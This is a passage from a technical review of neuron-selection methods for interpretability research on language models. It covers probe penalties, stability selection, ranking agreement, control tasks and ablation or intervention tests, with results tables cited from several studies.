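The number of subsamples matters too. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* kept neurons selected in more than 60% of 20 resamples. A neuron with a true selection probability of one half would pass that threshold about 13% of the time with 20 resamples, but only about 2% of the time with 100.

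### When correlated neurons split the vote

Stability selection can miss the most important signal in a layer if several neurons carry it. In the earlier example, five neurons carry a strong signal x and one carries a weak signal z. Suppose the five are near-copies, and L1 selects only one of them in each subsample, with small differences in the data determining which. Each copy then has a selection frequency of about 20%, while the z neuron can be selected every time. At a cut-off of 60%, the final set contains only the z neuron.

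*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) calls this problem vote splitting. It shows that stability selection with L1 tends to rank the members of a highly correlated group below a directly observed variable, even if that variable's signal is weaker.

The simplest remedy is to record how often at least one member of a group is selected, an option Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out. For the five copies, this would be 100%. Another option is to fit an elastic net to each subsample, with an L2 penalty strong enough to keep the whole group.

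Their other refinement, the randomised lasso, deals with variables like x₃ in Zhao and Yu's example, which L1 selects only because it can replace two relevant variables at a lower total penalty. The method multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor in every fit, so such a variable is no longer selected every time. In the gene test, this ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. The proof that it works assumes that no small group of variables is nearly redundant, so it doesn't cover near-copies. With those, the random penalties would just determine which copy is selected.

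Correlated groups also affect comparisons between L1 and L2, since L2 shares the weight among the whole group. A small overlap between the two lists is therefore expected in a layer with many correlated neurons, and doesn't show that either list is wrong.

To find out whether correlation is the cause, the researcher can list the unselected neurons that correlate strongly with each selected one, calculating the correlations separately within each label. Two neurons that both respond to past tense will correlate across the whole dataset even if they have nothing else in common. If each neuron's average is three within-label standard deviations higher on past-tense verbs than on other verbs, and their remaining variation is independent, then with classes of equal size their correlation is 0.69 overall but zero within each label. A high correlation within labels is therefore better evidence that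 one neuron could replace the other.

We can then recalculate the overlap, counting a neuron as matched if the other set contains it or a close substitute. If the plain overlap is low and the matched overlap is high, the two fits selected different neurons that carry the same signal. Random lists need the same calculation for comparison, because many neurons in a highly correlated layer will have a match by chance.

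### Other ways to rank the neurons

Refitting a method can't reveal a bias that appears in every fit, but comparing its results with those of methods that work differently might. Researchers have used three rankings for this in addition to the penalised probes.

The first is the mean-difference ranking described earlier, which Antverg and Belinkov call Probeless. When there are more than two labels, they add up the absolute differences over all pairs of labels.

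The Gaussian ranking comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020). The method models the activations for each label as a multivariate normal distribution, with an average for every neuron and a covariance for every pair. Deleting entries from the model fitted to all 768 neurons gives the model for any subset, without retraining. A greedy search first picks the neuron that best predicts the labels alone, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the prediction. The search can miss the best pair because it always keeps the first neuron it picks. The model also fits badly when activations don't follow a normal distribution.

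The third ranking, from Mu and Andreas (2020), uses intersection over union, or IoU. It counts a neuron as active on a word if the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold set at a high percentile. The neuron's score is the Jaccard similarity between the words on which it is active and the words with the property. If a neuron is active on 40 words, 50 words are past-tense verbs, and 30 words are in both groups, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. A neuron whose activation is lower on past-tense verbs than on other words gets a low score, although it would rank high by the size of its mean difference or probe weight.

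### How far six methods agree

Fan and colleagues compared these three rankings with L1, L2 and elastic-net probes. They used three 12-layer models (BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R), each with 768 hidden-state dimensions per layer. Their main results cover 20 part-of-speech tags, with a separate two-label probe for each tag. They set every penalty to 0.01 and compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

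The table gives the largest overlaps they report between pairs of methods in BERT.

| Methods | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Elastic net and mean difference | 66% |
| Elastic net and L1 | 64% |
| L1 and mean difference | 55% |
| Mean difference and IoU | 30% |
| L2 and any other method | 29% |
| Random list and any method | under 3% |

Fan and colleagues define overlap as Jaccard similarity in one place and as a plain intersection in another, so 64% could mean that two lists of 50 share 39 neurons (Jaccard) or 32 (intersection). Both are far above chance. Only two pairs of ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, and both pairs include the elastic net, although Fan and colleagues' summary applies the figure to the ranking methods in general.

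With these settings, the elastic net and L1 were almost certain to agree. The grid by Dalvi and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty dominates when the L1 and L2 strengths are equal, so the two methods are better regarded as slightly different versions of one method than as independent checks.

The low agreement for L2 may also depend on the penalty strength. As an L2 penalty becomes very strong, all the weights approach zero, and each becomes proportional to the slope of the loss at zero. For a two-label logistic probe, that slope is proportional to the neuron's mean difference, so a strong enough penalty gives exactly the mean-difference ranking for the same activations. The 29% agreement was measured at λ = 0.01, and refitting over a range of λ would show whether it reflects a real difference between the methods or mostly the choice of penalty.

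The agreement between the elastic net and the mean difference is more informative, because the elastic net fits all the neurons together, while the mean difference scores each one separately. But part of the 66% agreement may come from the penalty, since a strong L1 penalty also favours neurons with large mean differences.

### Scoring methods by their agreement

Since nobody knows which neurons encode a part of speech, Fan and colleagues proposed judging each method by its agreement with the others. Their first score, AvgOverlap, is a method's average Jaccard similarity with the other methods. Their second, NeuronVote, is the method's Jaccard similarity with a single list combined from the other methods' lists, in which a neuron gets more points the higher it ranks on each.

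The next table gives NeuronVote for part-of-speech tags in a middle layer and the last layer.

| Method | RoBERTa, layer 6 | RoBERTa, layer 12 | XLM-R, layer 6 | XLM-R, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |
| Elastic net | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| L1 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
| L2 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |
| IoU | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.344 |
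| Gaussian | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.153 |
| Random | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

L1 and the elastic net agree less with the other methods in the last layer, as the elastic net also did in BERT, while L2's agreement stays about the same or rises slightly. This fits the earlier explanation that the last layer's neurons are strongly correlated, but Fan and colleagues did not measure the correlations.

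They conclude that the mean difference is the most consistent method. It scored higher than the elastic net in every layer of RoBERTa and XLM-R, but in BERT the elastic net scored higher in nine of the 13 layers (counting the embedding layer), mostly by small margins, and the mean difference had a large lead only in the last. The AvgOverlap figures for the last layer need some caution, because five of the seven rows in the appendix have the same values for BERT and XLM-R, which looks like a copying error.

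Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar voters can form a "lobby" and outvote a better method that finds different neurons. Three of the six methods here are the same linear probe with different penalties. To test the effect, the researchers compared the elastic net with the mean difference under all 15 combinations of the other four methods. The mean difference won in 12. The elastic net won only when L1 voted alone (0.516 to 0.449) or with one other method (by less than 0.01). The mean difference therefore ranks above the elastic net under most combinations of voters, but the elastic net clearly benefits from the vote of a similar method.

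Voting among methods can't correct an error that all of them share, whichever methods are chosen. When the negatives are random words, as they were for Fan and colleagues, the verb neuron from the earlier example could be mistaken for a past-tense neuron. It has a large mean difference, a high IoU score and probably a large probe weight, so the methods would agree on it. Agreement is good evidence that a neuron separates the two classes in the dataset, but weak evidence that the classes isolate the right property.

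The reverse error, where a good ranking gets a low score, is also possible. The Gaussian method picks each neuron for what it adds to those already chosen, so it avoids the redundant neurons that a mean-difference ranking includes. It has the lowest scores, but we can't tell from the vote alone whether its list of neurons is bad or is a good list of complementary ones.

### The same property in two languages

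Ranking a multilingual model's neurons for one property in two languages is a harder test than refitting on the same text, because the words differ. Antverg and Belinkov did this for multilingual BERT. In layer 7, the mean-difference rankings for grammatical number (singular or plural) in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons (a Jaccard similarity of 0.54), compared with 13 expected by chance.

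The linear probe's rankings overlapped less between languages, and the Gaussian rankings hardly overlapped at all. Antverg and Belinkov consider this a possible weakness of the Gaussian method. The greedy search may also contribute. If the first neuron chosen differs between two languages, every later choice depends on that difference, so the lists can diverge even if the model encodes number in the same neurons in both languages.

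The 70 shared neurons can't come from memorised word forms in one dataset, and they are among the best evidence that a ranking can pick out the same neurons twice. But random lists are too weak a baseline. Mean-difference scores depend on scale, so dimensions with large activations tend to rank high for many properties at once. A better baseline is the overlap between rankings for different properties, such as number in Spanish and tense in French. If that overlap is also far above the 13 neurons expected from random lists, part of the agreement on number is not specific to number.

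This is a concern in XLM-R, where the mean-difference lists for any two combinations of language and property shared at least as many neurons as expected by chance, and usually more. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several properties and that the others are more redundant. Differences in scale could produce the same pattern, and standardising the activations before ranking would help distinguish the two explanations.

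They also compared the three methods on the same data. For every combination of language, property and layer, more neurons appeared in the top 100 of all three methods than the 1.69 expected by chance. The linear and mean-difference rankings usually overlapped the most, as in the comparison by Fan and colleagues.

### Equally good sets or noise

When two selections disagree, many sets of neurons may carry the property equally well, or the ranking may be mostly noise. Both cases can produce the same table of overlaps.

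Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tried to separate neurons for grammar from neurons for meaning. Their elastic-net probe predicted whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or forms one by itself. They trained it on ordinary newspaper sentences and on two altered versions, replacing a third of the words in one and two thirds in the other with words that fit the same grammatical context. The altered sentences kept most of their structure but made little sense. The table shows how many of the top neurons each pair of rankings shared.

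| Share of neurons kept | Expected by chance | Original and one third replaced | Original and two thirds replaced | The two altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 21.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 26.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 59.4% |

At the very top of the list, the overlap is 15 to 21 times what chance would give, so the rankings contain real information. But replacing a third of the words changed about four in five of the top neurons. Across the top half of the list, the overlap is only slightly above chance.

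Arps and colleagues conclude that different neurons capture grammar and meaning, and suggest that the probe relied more on grammar when the sentences made no sense. Their other results favour a simpler explanation, which is that many neurons are interchangeable, so even a small change in the training data could produce a very different list. A RoBERTa probe trained with a third of the words replaced was 94.7% accurate on the original sentences, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on those sentences. Accuracy also differed very little between probes on top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked neurons, and 20–30% of the neurons were enough to match the full set.

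The experiment lacks a comparison with a probe refitted on a second sample of ordinary sentences. If probes fitted to two such samples shared 80% of their top neurons, the drop to about 20% would be strong evidence that altering the words had changed which neurons the probe uses. If they shared only 25%, the change of sample alone could explain almost all of the drop. Arps and colleagues did repeat one experiment on unchanged data, reconstructing whole sentence structures, and the two sets of results agreed almost perfectly (96.3 out of 100). But that score compares the probes' predictions, and two probes can make nearly the same predictions while giving their largest weights to different neurons.

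## Checking whether the selected neurons carry the property

Two selections can share few neurons and still predict the property equally well, so low overlap doesn't show whether either selection is good. A more direct test is to remove all but the selected neurons and measure how well a probe predicts the property from them. Researchers do this in two ways, which can give very different results for the same neurons.

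### Masking and retraining

Masking and retraining both test the selected neurons without changing the language model. In masking, the researcher keeps the trained probe and sets the activations of all unselected neurons to zero in the test data. In retraining, she discards the old weights and fits a new probe on the selected neurons alone.

Suppose five neurons each equal 1 on past-tense verbs and 0 on other verbs. The probe gives each neuron a weight of 2 and has an offset of −5, so its score is +5 for past-tense verbs and −5 for other verbs. If we mask three of the five neurons, the scores become −1 and −5. The probe then never predicts past tense, and its accuracy is 50% if the classes are of equal size. If we mask two instead, the scores are +1 and −5, and accuracy stays at 100%. A probe retrained on any one of the five neurons would always be right.

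Masking therefore measures how much the original probe depends on the selected neurons, while retraining measures how much information they hold. Some of the drop in accuracy comes from replacing activations with zero. If we set the three masked neurons to their average of 0.5 instead, the scores are +2 and −2, and every prediction is correct. With standardised activations, zero is the average, so this problem disappears.

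Dalvi and colleagues ran both tests on a recurrent translation model from before transformers became common. The table gives the accuracies for English part-of-speech tags, in per cent. The probe using all neurons reached 93.5%.

| Neurons kept | Masked, top | Masked, bottom | Retrained, top | Retrained, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
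| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

At 10%, the gap between the top and bottom neurons is 54 points with masking and 8.5 with retraining. The bottom neurons have the smallest weights, so they barely affect the original probe's output, whatever they contain. The masking results therefore don't prove that the ranking is correct, although Dalvi and colleagues take them as proof. The retraining results better support their other conclusion, that the information is spread over many neurons but concentrated towards the top of the ranking.

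Even a probe retrained on the top 20% of neurons is slightly less accurate than giving each word its most frequent tag, which scores 91.6%. A retrained probe could therefore reach high accuracy using neurons that mostly identify the word.

After retraining, again with 10% of the neurons, the gap was wider in Dalvi and colleagues' recurrent language model than in their translation model, at 85.8% against 62.4% for English and 87.2% against 41.7% for German. They suggest that the translation model spreads information more widely, but add that the difference in architecture could be responsible. The language model reads text in only one direction, so it probably has half as many neurons, which would make its 10% a smaller set.

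Durrani and colleagues added random neurons to the masking test. They kept 20% of BERT's neurons, with these accuracies:

| Task | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.04 | 90.16 | 28.45 | 16.86 |
| Word meaning | 92.09 | 84.32 | 64.28 | 59.02 |
| Phrase boundaries | 95.01 | 89.01 | 75.83 | 66.82 |
| CCG grammatical role | 92.16 | 75.13 | 71.11 | 59.13 |

The selected neurons outperform random ones by over 60 points for parts of speech, but by only four for CCG tags. Durrani and colleagues infer that the network distributes information about complex tasks more widely and redundantly. They may be right, and the CCG task did need far more neurons after retraining. But the automatic search had also chosen much weaker penalties for CCG tags than for parts of speech. A weakly penalised probe spreads its weight over more neurons, so a random fifth of the neurons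 preserves more of the probe. The masking figures alone can't separate the effect of the task from that of the penalty.

### Why random neurons do so well

If many neurons carry the same signal, a large random set is likely to include some of them. Suppose 20 of a layer's 768 neurons carry it. A random set of 10 neurons includes at least one of them about 23% of the time, and a random set of 100 does so about 94% of the time. Redundancy therefore makes selection matter most for small sets. The effect would be similar if many neurons each carried a little information, because a large random set could combine them.

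Fan and colleagues retrained unpenalised two-label probes on small sets of BERT neurons. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over part-of-speech tags and layers.

| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| L1 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
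| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The lead of L1-selected neurons over random ones shrinks from 12 points to 4 as the sets grow. Fan and colleagues attribute the high random scores to the probe's capacity to memorise, but redundancy among the neurons would produce the same scores. We can't tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right.

They also argue that testing with a linear probe favours rankings that come from linear probes. The L2 result fits this, but L1 is also a linear probe and only ties with the mean difference at 70 and 100 neurons. L2 may have found sets of neurons that predict better together. Among the linear probes, L2's ranking agreed least with L1, the elastic net and the mean difference, yet it was the most accurate here, so agreement between methods and accuracy after retraining are different standards.

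### Newer models

Recent studies of large language models have found the same pattern with a harder property, whether the model's answer is false. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded feedforward neurons before the model began its answer, at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat formatting after the question. They ranked the neurons by a form of mean difference, kept as many as the hidden state has dimensions (several thousand), and trained L2 probes on them.

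Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| High variance but low score | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

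The random sets did slightly better than the selected neurons in all three models. Without this comparison, the selection would have looked successful, because the selected neurons beat a probe on the final layer's hidden state.

The bottom neurons performed close to chance, so the ranking separates informative neurons from uninformative ones. Scale may explain part of the gap. The linear probes used unscaled inputs, and the score depends on the size of each neuron's contribution, so the L2 penalty affects the bottom neurons more. Derogar Odolou and colleagues included the high-variance set to rule out low variance as the explanation, and that set still performed far worse than the selected neurons.

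Choosing neurons by rank rather than at random helped more when the sets were small. The researchers took the top 4 to 256 neurons from a ranking made on one dataset, then used them to train and test probes on two other datasets. For each size, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. Without this matching, a ranking could beat random sets just by favouring informative layers.

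On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every set size in all three models, and their lead was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they beat it only in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen. The advantage of the selected neurons therefore depends on the test data as well as on how many are selected.

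More neurons can also make a probe worse. In all four models in *Readable but Not Controllable*, probes on 500 random neurons did better than probes on the entire layer. For BioMistral, the AUROC was 0.807 with 500 neurons and 0.769 with the full layer. Performance peaked at roughly 300 to 750 neurons and then fell. In such a case, a claim that a small set recovers "all of the full layer's accuracy" is weak evidence, because the full layer's accuracy isn't the upper limit.

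Some properties seem to need very few neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. For each generator, 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 neurons were selected in at least 12 of 15 fits. Probes on these neurons alone were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for L2 probes on the full input. This is good evidence that the selected neurons are nearly sufficient for the task. Showing that they are more informative than other neurons would also require random sets of the same size to do much worse.

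### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may succeed because the neurons encode a grammatical property, or because it has learned which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to estimate how easily a probe can do the latter. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. Give every distinct word a random tag, drawn so that the tags keep their usual frequencies. "Walked" might become an adverb.
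2. Use that tag for every occurrence of the word, whatever its context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on the test data.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and matching it to the tag it had in training. For words that were not in the training data, it can be right only by chance.

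Keeping the same tag for every occurrence is essential. If we drew a new label for each occurrence, even a probe that had memorised all its training examples would do no better than chance on new examples, so the control could not detect memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, without this requirement.

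Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so the hidden layer mainly improved the probe's ability to learn arbitrary tags. They could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy by shrinking the hidden layer to ten units, using a suitable L2 penalty or training on less data. Selectivity figures from studies with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

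Durrani and colleagues used selectivity to check their selected neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, it was 14.45 with all 9,984 neurons and 31.68 with the selected 400. Subtracting these from the tagging accuracies gives control accuracies of 81.59% and 64.18%. Dropping 96% of the neurons therefore lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on the tagging task and by over 17 points on the control task.

Durrani and colleagues take the selected neurons' higher selectivity as a sign of less memorisation and of an effective selection. The first conclusion follows, but the second needs a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. A probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights to memorise with than one with 9,984, so 400 random neurons might also have high selectivity. The researchers calculated selectivity only for the full set and the selected neurons.

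Selectivity also depends on what the neurons encode. In ELMo, a linear probe had slightly lower tagging accuracy on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. One selected set of neurons could likewise have higher selectivity than another because it leaves out neurons that identify words, even if it carries no more grammatical information.

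*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that the network's activations contain nothing useful for a random task. They do contain word identity, so control accuracy doesn't purely measure the probe's capacity. The paper's probe, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, had 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations, which accounts for how hard the task is to learn as well as the final accuracy.

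A control task can detect only the shortcut it is designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often at early positions than at late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the shuffled control, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. A study of false answers might need a control that gives each subject one random label, so that all questions about the same city share a label.

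### A good probe or a good ranking

Accuracy after retraining depends on both the selected neurons and the probe trained on them. Researchers usually judge each ranking with the probe that produced it, which does not separate the two effects. Antverg and Belinkov call this the first pitfall of the usual method. To separate the effects, they paired a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with each of seven rankings. Three rankings came from the linear, Gaussian and mean-difference methods, three were those rankings reversed, and one was random. They tested every pairing on sets of up to 150 neurons, in 156 settings that varied the language, the grammatical property and the layer of multilingual BERT.

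In almost half of the settings, the results were what one would hope for. All three proper rankings beat the random one, which beat all the reversed ones. The other settings fell into two patterns:

- The Gaussian probe did so well that, beyond a certain number of neurons, it was more accurate with a random or reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own ranking.
- The Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own. In some of these settings, the Gaussian probe's accuracy fell as it received more neurons, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common label.

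A researcher who compared each method only with its own probe would attribute the probe's success in the first pattern and its failure in the second to the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov attribute the success largely to memorisation, because the linear probe was more selective in every setting once the sets were large enough. Most part-of-speech settings showed the first pattern, and many of their labels cover small, fixed groups of words, such as pronouns, that are easy to memorise. They attribute the failure to activations that don't follow the normal distribution the Gaussian probe assumes.

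The remedy is to compare rankings only under the same probe. Compared this way, each probe generally did best with a proper ranking, less well with a random one, and worst with a reversed one. All three methods therefore tend to put informative neurons near the top, even if the usual comparison between them is unreliable.

Surprisingly, the same linear probe was more accurate on small sets of neurons with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but its own ranking gave higher accuracy as the sets grew. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy search is more likely to miss the best sets as the number of neurons grows.

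The Gaussian ranking had the lowest agreement scores in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, but voting between methods did not show whether its neurons were bad, or good but different from the other methods' choices. Its success with another method's probe favours the second explanation for small sets, although the two studies used different models and properties.

### What a study should report

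Most of these comparisons cost little once the activations are on disk, because they only require fitting more probes. A study that claims its selected neurons carry a property should include at least the following:

- **A curve over set size.** The researcher retrains the probe on the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full layer, choosing the penalty strength again at each size. A lead at 10 neurons that disappears by 300 means that the ranking finds compact sets, while the property is also readable elsewhere.
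- **Random and reversed baselines.** Each size needs many random sets, matched by layer if the selection spans several, and the paper should report their spread as well as their average. A reversed ranking that does nearly as well as the original is strong evidence of redundancy.
- **A second probe.** It should be of a different type from the one behind the ranking, and every ranking should go through both.
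- **Selectivity.** The researcher needs it for the selected neurons and for random sets of the same size, with a control task that imitates the most likely shortcut.

She also has to choose the neurons without using the test questions. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and only a few hundred questions, much of the top-ranked neurons' correlation with the label can be due to chance. If she ranked the neurons using the test questions too, part of that chance correlation would inflate the test accuracy, and the selected neurons could beat random ones even if none of them carried the property.

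## Checking whether the model uses the selected neurons

The tests so far do not alter the language model. To find out whether it relies on the selected neurons, a researcher has to intervene on them and measure the effect on its output.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can use any pattern that separates the labels, whether or not later layers respond to it. Suppose neurons A and B both equal 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the next layer computes its score for a plural verb as 4A + 0B. An L2 probe gives them equal weights because their activations are identical. But setting A to zero removes the model's preference for a plural verb, while setting B to zero doesn't change the score. The two neurons differ only in their outgoing weights, which aren't part of the probe's data.

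Probes can also detect some properties that are by-products of other information the model represents. For example, a model that keeps track of which word it is processing has to distinguish "walked" from "walk", so a probe can recover tense from those activations even if the model doesn't use tense at that point.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this gap for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many. The features with the largest probe weights overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's behaviour. Changing the features used only by the probe altered its output but not the model's behaviour. Some features did affect both, so probe weights can still suggest candidates to test. The study tested features rather than neurons, but the argument about outgoing weights applies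 to both.

### Replacing a neuron's value

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 7 and is higher for past-tense verbs. Setting it to zero removes the information about tense, but it also gives later layers a value they never received in training. The resulting errors may therefore be unrelated to tense.

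In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) distinguish these two kinds of harm and compare several replacement values. They studied attention neurons, the coordinates of the vector that an attention step computes before applying its final matrix. They picked half of these neurons at random and replaced their values. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that two language models then predicted correctly.

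| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.05 | 55.05 |
| The neuron's most common value | 51.30 | 44.54 |
| The neuron's average | 49.71 | 42.39 |
| Zero | 48.03 | 41.77 |
| Its value on random tokens | 26.10 | 27.51 |
| Its value on generated text | 17.93 | 29.90 |

All five replacements remove the information about the current text that the neurons would have passed to later layers, so any differences in their effects must come from the replacement values. In Mistral, changing the replacement value alone reduces accuracy from 51% to 18%. No single value is always the safest choice. In RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons replaced, zero did better than the most common value (11.20% against 6.37%).

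Mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference dataset, usually keeps the model closer to its normal state than zero ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared the two while cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task, and found that preserving performance required keeping more parts under zero ablation. But the average can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest.

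Resampling copies the neuron's value from another input, so the value is always one that the neuron really takes. The copied value can still give later layers wrong information, because it reflects a different text. The unusual source texts probably also contributed to the poor results for resampling in the table. Pochinkov and colleagues note that other researchers copy values between prompts built for a specific task.

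*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the term "spoofing" for the harm from misleading replacement values, and proposes searching for the constant that damages the model least. If another replacement that doesn't depend on the input does more damage than this constant, the extra damage is entirely due to spoofing. The best constant may still cause some spoofing, since every possible value of a neuron may convey something to later layers.

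Ablation can also understate how much a model uses a neuron, because other components may compensate for the loss. Suppose five neurons each equal +1 when a noun is feminine and −1 when it is masculine, and the model predicts "feminine" if their sum is positive. For a feminine noun, setting four of them to zero leaves a sum of +1, so the prediction stays the same even though the model uses all five neurons.

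Moving three of the neurons from +1 to −1 gives a sum of −1 and changes the prediction to "masculine". This kind of intervention shifts activations towards the average for another label. It passes evidence for the other answer to later layers, whereas ablation only removes evidence for the current one. A gentler option is to multiply activations by a factor, such as 0.5 or 1.5, and increase the change gradually.

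### Moving neurons in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov tried both zeroing and moving hidden-state dimensions in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. They gave the model English, Spanish and French sentences with no words masked, so the correct output at each position was the word already there. At every word with the property, they changed the top k dimensions and then ran the remaining layers.

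The first measure, the error rate, is the share of words that the model got wrong after the intervention. The second, which we can call the on-target rate, is the share of all predictions that kept the word's dictionary form but changed the property. In an intervention on tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as on target, but changing it to "prepared" does not.

In most settings, setting about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not raise the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if". With 600 to 700 dimensions at zero, it often produced meaningless punctuation. The on-target rate stayed very low throughout, and in some settings a reversed ranking did better than the original one. These errors reflect general damage to the model, so they are weak evidence of which dimensions it uses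 for gender or tense.

The model may still use the first 400 dimensions, though. It only had to reproduce a word from its input, and its hidden state probably encodes that word's identity redundantly.

To move a neuron from label z towards label z′, Antverg and Belinkov used the formula

new hⱼ = hⱼ + αⱼ(qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z)),

where qⱼ(z) is neuron j's average activation on words with label z. The coefficient αⱼ falls from β for the first neuron in the ranking to zero for the last. They tried values of β from 1 to 12 on development data and settled on 8, because smaller values changed the property less often and larger ones caused more unrelated errors.

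For Spanish gender in layer 2, they compared the two interventions on the same 50 neurons, chosen by mean difference.

| Intervention | Error rate | On-target rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the neurons | 49% | 37% |
| Setting them to zero | 1% | 0% |

More than a third of the words kept their dictionary form and changed gender, and another 12% came out wrong in some other way. This is strong evidence that later layers respond to these 50 neurons as information about gender. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the interventions were so large. With β = 8, a top-ranked neuron whose averages are +1 and −1 moves from +1 to −15. In the example with five neurons, that one neuron would outweigh the other four.

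### Comparing three rankings

As k grows, the on-target rate rises and then levels off. Antverg and Belinkov recorded the rate at that point and the number of neurons it took. A better ranking should reach a higher rate with fewer neurons. The table gives their results for two properties, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Property and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
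| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, layer 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |

They conclude that the mean-difference ranking is the most effective for interventions and tends to select neurons that the model uses. Its on-target rate was higher than the linear probe's in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, property and layer. It also caused more unrelated errors, which they take as a sign that it selects neurons the model uses for other properties too.

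In XLM-R, the two rankings were nearly tied. The mean difference had the higher rate in 11 combinations and the linear probe in eight, with five equal. Antverg and Belinkov then ran the test on three single-language models to break the tie, and there the mean difference led by 13 to eight, with three equal. For English tense, however, the linear probe's ranking had the higher rate in all three layers of all three models tested on it, although it usually needed more neurons.

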